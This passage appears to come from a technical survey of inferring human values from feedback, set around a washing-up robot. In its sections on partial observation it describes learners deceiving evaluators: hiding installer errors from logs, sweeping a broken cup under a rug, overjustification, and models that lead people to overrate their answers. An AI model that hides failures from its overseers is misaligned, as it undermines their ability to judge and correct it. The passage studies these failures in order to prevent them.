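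Some evidence suggests that real systems get stuck this way. Marklund and colleagues point to a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, in which programs learned Atari games from people's judgments. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high at the top of the ladder, and the program stayed there indefinitely. The dog trainers who praised each step along the path created a similar loop, but their learner collected its reward by walking in circles past the house, whereas the washing-up robot is rewarded for standing still.

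The failure comes from the teacher model, so a better model can prevent it. Suppose the learner knows that the teacher judges by value, and it has the values 0, 20 and 23 from the comparisons. It can then work backwards with the transition probabilities. Up to a constant, the reward of a state is its value minus the value expected one step later under the best action:

| State | Value | Best expected value one step later | Difference | With 2 added |
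|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing to wash | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Cup soaking | 20 | 23 | −3 | −1 |
| Cup clean | 23 | 0 | 23 | 25 |

The same comparisons that led to the worst policy now give exactly the right rewards. ValueWalk uses the same idea when it computes rewards from proposed Q-values.

Alternatively, the learner can treat the judgments as measures of progress. If the reward for a step is the increase in value and not the value reached, a soaking cup earns 20 once and then nothing, so leaving it to soak gains nothing more. This is potential shaping again, and the designer can add it to the true reward without changing the best policy. Marklund and colleagues also mention work by Knox and colleagues on teachers who judge an action against the best one available. Washing the soaking cup then scores 0 and leaving it scores −3. A learner that treats these scores as rewards still finds the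 best policy, but Knox and colleagues found that it did poorly in practice when the scores were only approximate.

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) proposes that learners represent why a person values something. In its example, Miriam gets a flu vaccination, and a learner might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. The paper instead proposes a network of causes and effects in which the value of an outcome is its own reward plus the difference it makes to other outcomes. If flu is worth −10 to Miriam and the vaccine lowers her risk from 10% to 4%, being vaccinated is worth 0.6 to her. If she were already immune, it would be worth nothing. A learner using this network could predict that she would welcome other protection against flu.

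De Font-Reaulx offers no experiments, and he goes too far in presenting this as a correction to inverse reinforcement learning in general. The exponential formula for demonstrations uses Q-values, which already include later consequences, so a learner whose states include the flu can attribute Miriam's choice to it. The criticism does apply to learners that treat every judgment as a reward, and to models that leave out the flu.

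All these corrections work only if the teacher and learner expect the same consequences. Suppose washing fails half the time and leaves the cup soaking, but the teacher believes it always works and still gives the three states values of 0, 20 and 23. A learner that knows the true odds expects a value of only 21.5 one step after it starts washing. Working backwards from there, it infers that a soaking cup is worth +0.5 to the teacher, who actually dislikes it.

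## What changes when teacher and learner do not share states

The last washing-up example went wrong because the teacher and the learner expected different things to happen. The assumption of shared states can also fail if the teacher is mistaken about what has already happened, or describes the world in terms that the learner lacks. Bayes' rule still applies in these cases, but the feedback depends on the teacher's picture of the world as well as the rewards.

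### When the teacher misses part of what happened

In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), Lang and colleagues study teachers who judge events they only partly observe. In one of their examples, an agent installs software and a person reads the log. The agent can run the installer so that error messages stay out of the log, so a person who finds an empty log has to guess whether it hides an error. They model the person's beliefs as a few probabilities, such as the probability that an empty log hides an error.

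The same thing can happen with the cup. Suppose it is an heirloom that starts in a cupboard, and the teacher values it at 1 on the table, 0 in the cupboard and −12 if it breaks. A cup moved to the cluttered table still falls one time in ten, and this one would break if it fell. Ignoring discounting, moving it is worth $0.9 - 1.2 = -0.3$, so the robot should leave it in the cupboard. But if the cup breaks, the robot can sweep the pieces under the rug, and the teacher, who looks in later, will see no cup, exactly as if it had stayed in the cupboard. Suppose the teacher thinks such tricks are rare and, on seeing no cup, assigns a probability of only 0.01 to its being broken under the rug. The teacher then rates that view at $0.01 \times (-12) = -0.12$.

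| What happened | Value to the teacher | What the teacher sees | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup on the table | 1 | the cup | 1 |
| Cup still in the cupboard | 0 | no cup | −0.12 |
| Cup broken, pieces on the floor | −12 | the pieces | −12 |
| Cup broken, pieces under the rug | −12 | no cup | −0.12 |

A learner that assumes each rating applies to what really happened will mistake the last column for the teacher's rewards. It then expects 0.888 from moving the cup and sweeping up after any accident, compared with −0.12 from leaving the cup in the cupboard. So it moves the cup and hides the pieces if the cup breaks, a plan whose true value is −0.3. The learner can trick the teacher this way because it knows more about the kitchen than the teacher does.

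Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe two problems that can arise here, deceptive inflation, as in the rug example, and overjustification, where the learner sacrifices too much to make a good impression. As an example of overjustification, suppose the robot has no rug but can leave the cupboard door open to show that the cup is safe, which lets in dust and makes the outcome 0.05 worse for the teacher. An open door gets a rating of −0.05 and a closed one −0.12, so the robot leaves the door open, although the teacher would be better off with it closed.

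They also list cases from experiments. In a 2017 simulation, a robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, and people who watched it on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. More recently, language models have led people with little time or expertise to overrate the models' answers and programs.

The remedy is to include the teacher's beliefs in the teacher model. Let $b(\xi \mid o)$ be the probability that the teacher gives to the course of events $\xi$ after observing $o$, and let $G(\xi)$ be its total reward. The rating is then

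$$G_O(o) = \sum_{\xi} b(\xi \mid o)\, G(\xi).$$

If the learner knows $b$ and assumes that a broken cup is equally bad wherever the pieces are, it can solve for the rewards. The cup on the table is worth 1 and a broken cup is worth −12. For the cupboard, $0.99\,c + 0.01 \times (-12) = -0.12$, so $c = 0$. The learner can then use these rewards in its own states, so it knows that sweeping the pieces under the rug gains nothing.

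Without the assumption about broken cups, the pieces under the rug have a value $h$ of their own, and $0.99\,c + 0.01\,h = -0.12$ is one equation with two unknowns. The true values, 0 and −12, satisfy it. So do $c = -0.2$ and $h = 7.8$, which describe a teacher who would be delighted to find broken china under the rug. More ratings of the same views cannot rule this teacher out. Lang and Forré give a general formula for what stays open:

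$$\text{ambiguity} = \Lambda\left(\ker \mathcal{E} \cap \mathcal{V}\right).$$

Here $\mathcal{V}$ is the space of reward functions that the designer allows, $\mathcal{E}$ maps a reward function to ratings, and $\Lambda$ maps it to true totals. The kernel $\ker \mathcal{E}$ contains the changes in reward that leave every rating unchanged. The formula gives the set of effects that these changes have on the true totals. In the kitchen example, the assumption that broken is broken makes $\mathcal{V}$ so small that the only such change is zero.

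The learner does more harm by underestimating the teacher's suspicion that the cup is broken than by overestimating it. If the teacher's probability is 0.01 and the learner assumes 0.05, the learner infers that the cupboard is worth 0.51 and still leaves the cup there. A teacher whose probability is 0.05 rates the empty view at −0.6. A learner that assumes 0.01 then infers that the cupboard is worth −0.48, which is worse than the cluttered table's −0.3, so it moves the cup to the table.

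### A teacher who plans with a simpler picture

A teacher who sees everything that happens may still have expected something else. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, begin with a person waiting to cross a road who is standing in the bike lane without realising it. An observer who assumes that this person knows about bike lanes might conclude that they want a bicycle to hit them. People leave details out of their plans to save effort, and Rane and colleagues call the simplified picture that remains a construal. Their learner infers this picture together with the reward function:

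$$P(R, \tilde T \mid \xi) \propto P(R, \tilde T) \prod_{(s,a) \in \xi} \pi_{R,\tilde T}(a \mid s).$$

Here $\tilde T$ stands for the transition probabilities the teacher plans with, and $\pi_{R,\tilde T}$ is the policy of a noisily rational teacher who wants $R$ and believes $\tilde T$. The usual method fixes $\tilde T$ at the true probabilities.

Take the tilted table from the beginning. Suppose a cup slides off it nine times in ten, while a teacher who hasn't noticed the tilt expects a fall only one time in ten. The teacher either likes cups on the table (1,0,0) or likes them on the floor (0,0,1), and can use the table or the sink. With $\beta = 5$ and no discounting, the teacher uses the table with these probabilities:

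| Candidate (T, S, F) | Teacher knows about the tilt | Teacher doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| (1,0,0) | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| (0,0,1) | 0.99 | 0.62 |

The teacher now uses the table ten times. A learner that starts with even odds on the two reward functions and assumes the teacher is well informed becomes 99% sure that the teacher likes cups on the floor. A learner that also gives even odds to the teacher being well informed or ignorant stays at 0.5 for each reward function, because a well-informed teacher who likes broken cups behaves exactly like an ignorant one who doesn't.

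So joint inference doesn't find the right answer here, but it avoids certainty about the wrong one. To find the right answer, the learner needs a situation in which the two pictures agree. If the teacher also uses a level table once, where no cup falls, the joint learner's probability for (1,0,0) rises to 0.67, and a second use raises it to 0.80. The other learner's probability rises only to 0.02 after the first use.

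Rane and colleagues ran an experiment with the same structure. In their story, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food place. The bakery may be in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building, and she may not know that any of the buildings are unlocked. In the simulation, the buildings are three-by-three blocks of squares in a grid, and walkers can pass through the lighter squares, called notches. The four kinds of walker differed in whether they preferred the pink or the yellow goal and whether they understood notches. Each walked through three grids.

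A walker who prefers pink but doesn't understand notches reaches the pink goal in only one of the three grids and settles for yellow in the other two. The learner that inferred only rewards confidently concluded that this walker preferred yellow, while the joint learner correctly inferred a preference for pink. For walkers who understood notches, the two learners did about equally well.

Rane and colleagues then showed the same walks to 100 people. In the hard case, 70 of them identified the preferred goal, and in each of the other three cases at least 98 did. Across the four cases, their judgments correlated at 0.97 with the joint learner's and 0.76 with the other learner's. Four points are very few for a correlation, so the number of people who identified the goal is more informative. But the instructions had told participants that walkers might overlook the notches, and that everyone heads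 for the preferred goal if it seems accessible. People can evidently reason about how someone else sees an environment once they know what that person might overlook. The study doesn't test whether they would think of this possibility without being told.

The paper also bounds how much a learner can lose by ignoring the teacher's picture. The gap in performance is at most

$$\frac{\gamma\, |R|^{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; \max_{s,a} \lVert T(\cdot \mid s,a) - \tilde T(\cdot \mid s,a) \rVert_1.$$

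Rane and colleagues describe this bound as tight and take it as a warning that the risk grows rapidly. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound multiplies the difference between the two pictures by 380, but the total rewards of any two policies can differ by at most 20. The bound is therefore informative only when the two pictures differ by less than about 0.05. They differ by 1.6 for the tilted table, so the grid experiment is better evidence that the loss is real.

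Scaling up will be hard. If the teacher may notice or overlook each of ten details, there are 1,024 possible pictures, and the learner has to solve a planning problem for every combination of a picture and a reward function. Rane and colleagues wrote the two possible pictures into their program by hand, and say this would clearly be insufficient in real settings. The learner can also explain almost anything the teacher does as a misunderstanding, so the prior over pictures matters as much as the prior over biases did for a fully informed teacher.

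### Features that the learner cannot see

A robot whose states don't distinguish a cracked cup from an intact one has a different problem, since it may agree with the teacher about everything it can describe. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) measures how much worse a learner can do because of such a gap. In its model, the teacher describes each state by a list of numbers $\phi(s)$, and the reward is $w^* \cdot \phi(s)$, the sum of those numbers weighted by a vector $w^*$ of length 1. The learner sees only $A\phi(s)$, where $A$ is a matrix called the learner's worldview. In the simplest case, $A$ deletes some of the numbers.

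The learner watches demonstrations and looks for a policy with the same discounted feature totals as the teacher's, as far as it can see them. Any difference that $A$ maps to zero escapes its notice. The teaching risk is the largest reward that such a difference can carry:

$$\rho(A; w^*) = \max_{Av = 0,\ \lVert v \rVert \le 1} w^* \cdot v.$$

Suppose the teacher cares about two features, whether the cup is in the sink (weight 0.6) and whether it is intact (weight 0.8).

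| What the learner sees | A difference it cannot see | Teaching risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both features | none | 0 |
| Only whether the cup is in the sink | intact or cracked | 0.8 |
| Only whether the cup is intact | in the sink or elsewhere | 0.6 |
| Only the sum of the two | cracked in the sink, or intact elsewhere | 0.14 |

The sensor in the last row is poor, but it happens to suit this teacher because the two situations it confuses are worth nearly the same (0.6 and 0.8). A learner can therefore do well without the teacher's concepts if the distinctions its own concepts miss matter little to the teacher.

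If the learner matches the teacher perfectly in every feature it can see, their total true rewards differ by at most the risk $\rho$ times the distance between their full feature totals. Haug and colleagues extend this bound to a learner that matches only approximately by adding a term for the error. When the risk is large, the learner can still do poorly after seeing good demonstrations. In their example, five cells in a row have rewards −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 (up to scale), and the learner can only tell whether it is in the middle cell. Because that cell's reward is zero, the learner can't see anything the teacher cares about, and the risk is 1, the maximum.

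The best policy goes right and then moves back and forth between the last two cells, averaging 0.75 per step. Its mirror image goes left and averages −0.75, and this learner cannot tell the two apart. The teacher can limit the loss from a wrong choice by demonstrating a worse policy. If the teacher moves back and forth between the middle cell and its right-hand neighbour, the average is 0.25, and the only other deterministic policy that looks the same to the learner averages −0.25.

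Haug and colleagues also prove that if the set of achievable feature totals has a smooth boundary, then whenever the risk is above zero, the teacher's best policy looks suboptimal under any reward function the learner can express. A learner that cannot explain a good teacher's behavior might then suspect that it is missing a feature. With finitely many states and actions, however, the set has corners, and a policy at a corner can be best for many reward functions. For example, if the teacher can always put an intact cup in the sink, a learner that sees only the sink will find nothing odd about the teacher's behavior, although the risk is 0.8.

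Their solution is for the teacher to add features to the learner's worldview one at a time, for instance by fitting a sensor, choosing at each step the feature that reduces the risk most. In the kitchen example, adding a crack detector reduces the risk to zero. The teacher must know both $w^*$ and $A$. The learner can't calculate its own risk, because that requires knowing the weights it is trying to find.

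### Whose states should hold the values

Deleting features is a mild case of the teacher and learner having different ontologies. An ontology here means a set of states together with the rules for how they change and what an agent observes in each. When the ontologies differ, the designer has to decide which one the inferred values should refer to.

Nearly every method so far has defined the teacher's preferences over the learner's states, which assumes that the teacher plans with the learner's model. Suppose a robot's model includes the fact that very hot water cracks the glaze on a cup, but the teacher's ontology doesn't include water temperature, and the teacher keeps putting cups into hot water. In the robot's state space, this looks like either a preference for cracked glaze or a mistake. If the robot treats it as a mistake, its model of the teacher must explain why the mistake recurs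 at every hot sink and never at a cold one. That is hard to do without describing how the teacher sees the kitchen, so the model of the teacher's errors ends up including the teacher's ontology.

The other option is to infer the teacher's ontology along with a utility function on it, and then decide how to act. The robot could simply imitate the teacher. It could also search for the plan that looks best in the teacher's ontology, which makes use of its greater skill at searching but not of its better predictions, so the cups would still go into hot water. To use its own predictions, it has to translate the values. Let $\omega$ be a history in the learner's ontology, and let $\varphi(\omega)$ give the probability that each history $h$ in the teacher's ontology is the best description of it. The translated utility is

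$$U_{\text{learner}}(\omega) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \varphi(\omega)}\left[U_{\text{teacher}}(h)\right].$$

For a cup balanced on the rim of the sink, $\varphi$ might give 0.7 to "in the sink" and 0.3 to "on the floor". If these are worth 1 and 0, the history is worth 0.7.

A cup with cracked glaze at the bottom of the sink is harder to translate. If $\varphi$ maps it to "in the sink", the cup gets a full score despite the cracks. A planner that compares many histories will tend to pick those that the translation makes look better than they are, just as the highest-scoring of 16 attempts tends to have an inflated score. The translation therefore has to be reliable in situations the teacher has never imagined, including histories in which the robot manipulates the teacher. Those should be translated as a loss of the teacher's autonomy.

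One objection is that translating between the learner's states and the teacher's is the wrong place to start. Much of what people know may not be a coarser description of the learner's states, in which case no map of this kind exists. Even a perfect translation would leave Christiano's easy goal inference problem unsolved, whereas a solution to that problem would probably also handle mistakes that come from a faulty picture of the world. The objection is persuasive for learners that have to infer human values in general, but translation could still help a machine with a concrete physical goal, such as making diamonds, keep that goal as its model of physics improves.

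De Blanc's *Ontological crises in artificial agents' value systems* (2011) deals with this last situation, in which an agent replaces its own ontology and has to carry its utility function over. According to the essay *What’s a good ontology?* (2015), the paper holds that small changes in an ontology should lead to "near-isomorphisms" between utility functions, meaning that the old and new functions should correspond almost state by state. If the robot learns to distinguish an intact cup on the floor from a broken one, the table and the sink can keep their values, and both kinds of floor can start with the old value for the floor. This is a sensible default, but it is only a guess. A teacher who disliked cups on the floor because they break may not mind an intact one there. The essay describes de Blanc's work as a preliminary attempt and says much remains to be done on which changes to a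 model leave its answers unchanged.

The teacher's concepts can change too. *Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values* argues that people revise their concepts when they meet something sufficiently new, in ways that depend on their values. For example, a teacher who only wants a cup out of the way will count a plastic tub on the table as a sink, while one who wants to rinse the cup will not. If that is right, a learner can't finish the translation before inferring the teacher's values, because it needs some of those values to extend the translation. The argument is informal, but it counts against any plan to learn a fixed dictionary of human concepts and then rely on it in unfamiliar situations.

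### A belief model that covers the true one

Lang and Forré try to do without an explicit dictionary. They consider it unrealistic that people form probabilities over whole sequences of states, as the 2024 model requires. In their version, the teacher thinks in features, such as whether a program is valid. The course of events $\xi$ has true feature strengths $\lambda(\xi)$, the teacher who observes $o$ believes in feature strengths $\epsilon(o)$, and each feature has a reward, collected in a list $r$. Then

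$$G(\xi) = \lambda(\xi) \cdot r, \qquad G_O(o) = \epsilon(o) \cdot r.$$

The learner observes the ratings $G_O$ and tries to infer the true totals $G$. A belief model consists of the features, the two functions $\lambda$ and $\epsilon$, and the space $\mathcal{V}$ of rewards that the designer allows.

One example is a person who evaluates code. The features are security flaws, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One program is valid but has a security flaw that the evaluator overlooks. If the evaluator never notices a flaw in any program, the ratings give no information about the reward for flaws, and the learner may reward them. The learner can do better if the evaluator also rates a second program with the same features and does spot its flaw. If the ratings are 2 for the first program and −3 for the second, the learner infers that validity is worth 2 and a flaw −5. It can then correct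 the first program's rating from 2 to −3, because it knows that the evaluator missed the flaw.

In general, the learner can recover every true total if each $\lambda(\xi)$ is a linear combination of the believed strengths $\epsilon(o)$. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if it leaves no ambiguity. The linear condition is sufficient for completeness, and it is also necessary if $\mathcal{V}$ contains all possible rewards. In practice, the evaluator may miss a fault many times but must believe it is present at least once.

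So far the learner has had to know the evaluator's features and beliefs exactly, which is not feasible when the evaluator is a real person. The main result relaxes this requirement, so the learner does not have to find out what the evaluator's features are. One belief model covers another if, for every reward allowed in the second, some reward allowed in the first gives the same true totals and the same ratings. The theorem states that if the learner's model covers the true one and is complete, then any reward allowed in the learner's model that reproduces all the ratings also gives the correct total for every course of events.

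A linear translation is enough to guarantee covering, provided that $\mathcal{V}$ in the learner's model excludes nothing that the translation needs. Write the learner's versions of the two functions with hats, and suppose there is a matrix $\Psi$ with

$$\Psi \hat\lambda(\xi) = \lambda(\xi) \quad \text{and} \quad \Psi \hat\epsilon(o) = \epsilon(o)$$

for every course of events and every observation. For any reward $r$, the learner can use $\hat r = \Psi^\top r$, since

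$$\hat\lambda(\xi) \cdot \Psi^\top r = \Psi\hat\lambda(\xi) \cdot r = \lambda(\xi) \cdot r,$$

and the same holds for the ratings.

For example, suppose a washing-up robot's teacher counts all washed cups, including any that crack, at 1 each, and cracked cups at −3 each. The robot counts intact cups and cracked cups. The teacher's count of washed cups is the sum of the robot's two counts, so a translation exists. In the robot's terms, an intact cup is worth 1 and a cracked one $1 - 3 = -2$. The robot gets these values by fitting the ratings, without knowing $\Psi$. The second equation must also hold, so if the teacher mistakes a cracked cup for an intact one, the robot's model of the teacher's beliefs must count it as intact too.

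A covering model may distinguish more states than the teacher does, but then the restriction on rewards has to make up for the extra detail. Lang and Forré show this with a hand and a button on a two-by-two grid. The teacher watches from below, so they can't see how high up either one is, and they don't care which way round the scene is. A learner that distinguishes all 16 positions can recover the true totals if it allows rewards only for pressing the button and requires them to be the same in rotated and mirrored scenes. If it drops the symmetry requirement, it can add 1 to the reward for pressing in one scene and subtract 1 in the mirror image without changing any rating, because the teacher can't tell the two scenes apart.

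For real tasks, Lang and Forré propose taking the features from a large pretrained model, whose internal activations on the whole course of events serve as $\hat\lambda$. The learner fits a linear reward function to the ratings, using activations that represent what the evaluator believes, and then applies the same function to $\hat\lambda$. Lang and Forré see some support for a linear translation in work on sparse autoencoders, which map a language model's activations linearly to features that people can interpret.

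Getting $\hat\epsilon$ right is, by their own account, the most speculative part. If the evaluator lacks only information, the designer can show the model only what the evaluator saw. If the evaluator also lacks skill, the designer might prompt the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable training checkpoint. Such a prompt can change what the model writes, but it is unclear whether it changes the activations to match. A model imitating a person who overlooks a flaw may still represent the flaw internally. The fitted reward would then attribute the evaluator's approval to the flaw, which is the mistake the method is meant to prevent.

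The paper contains no experiments, and the theorem requires an exact translation and exact ratings. Lang and Forré leave an approximate version of the theorem to future work, along with rewards that aren't linear in the features. The completeness condition is also demanding for a large model. If the activations for possible courses of events span 4,000 dimensions and the rewards are unrestricted, the evaluator has to rate at least 4,000 observations, chosen so that the model's versions of the evaluator's beliefs also span those dimensions.

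They suggest starting with simulated evaluators whose features and beliefs the researcher knows, in worlds small enough to compute the ambiguity directly. These tests could also cover comparisons, where the guarantee fails even if the translation is exact. Comparisons determine the ratings only up to an added constant. If the strengths of all the features always sum to a fixed number, the reward that adds a constant to every rating adds the same constant to every true total, but the activations of a large model usually don't sum to a fixed number.
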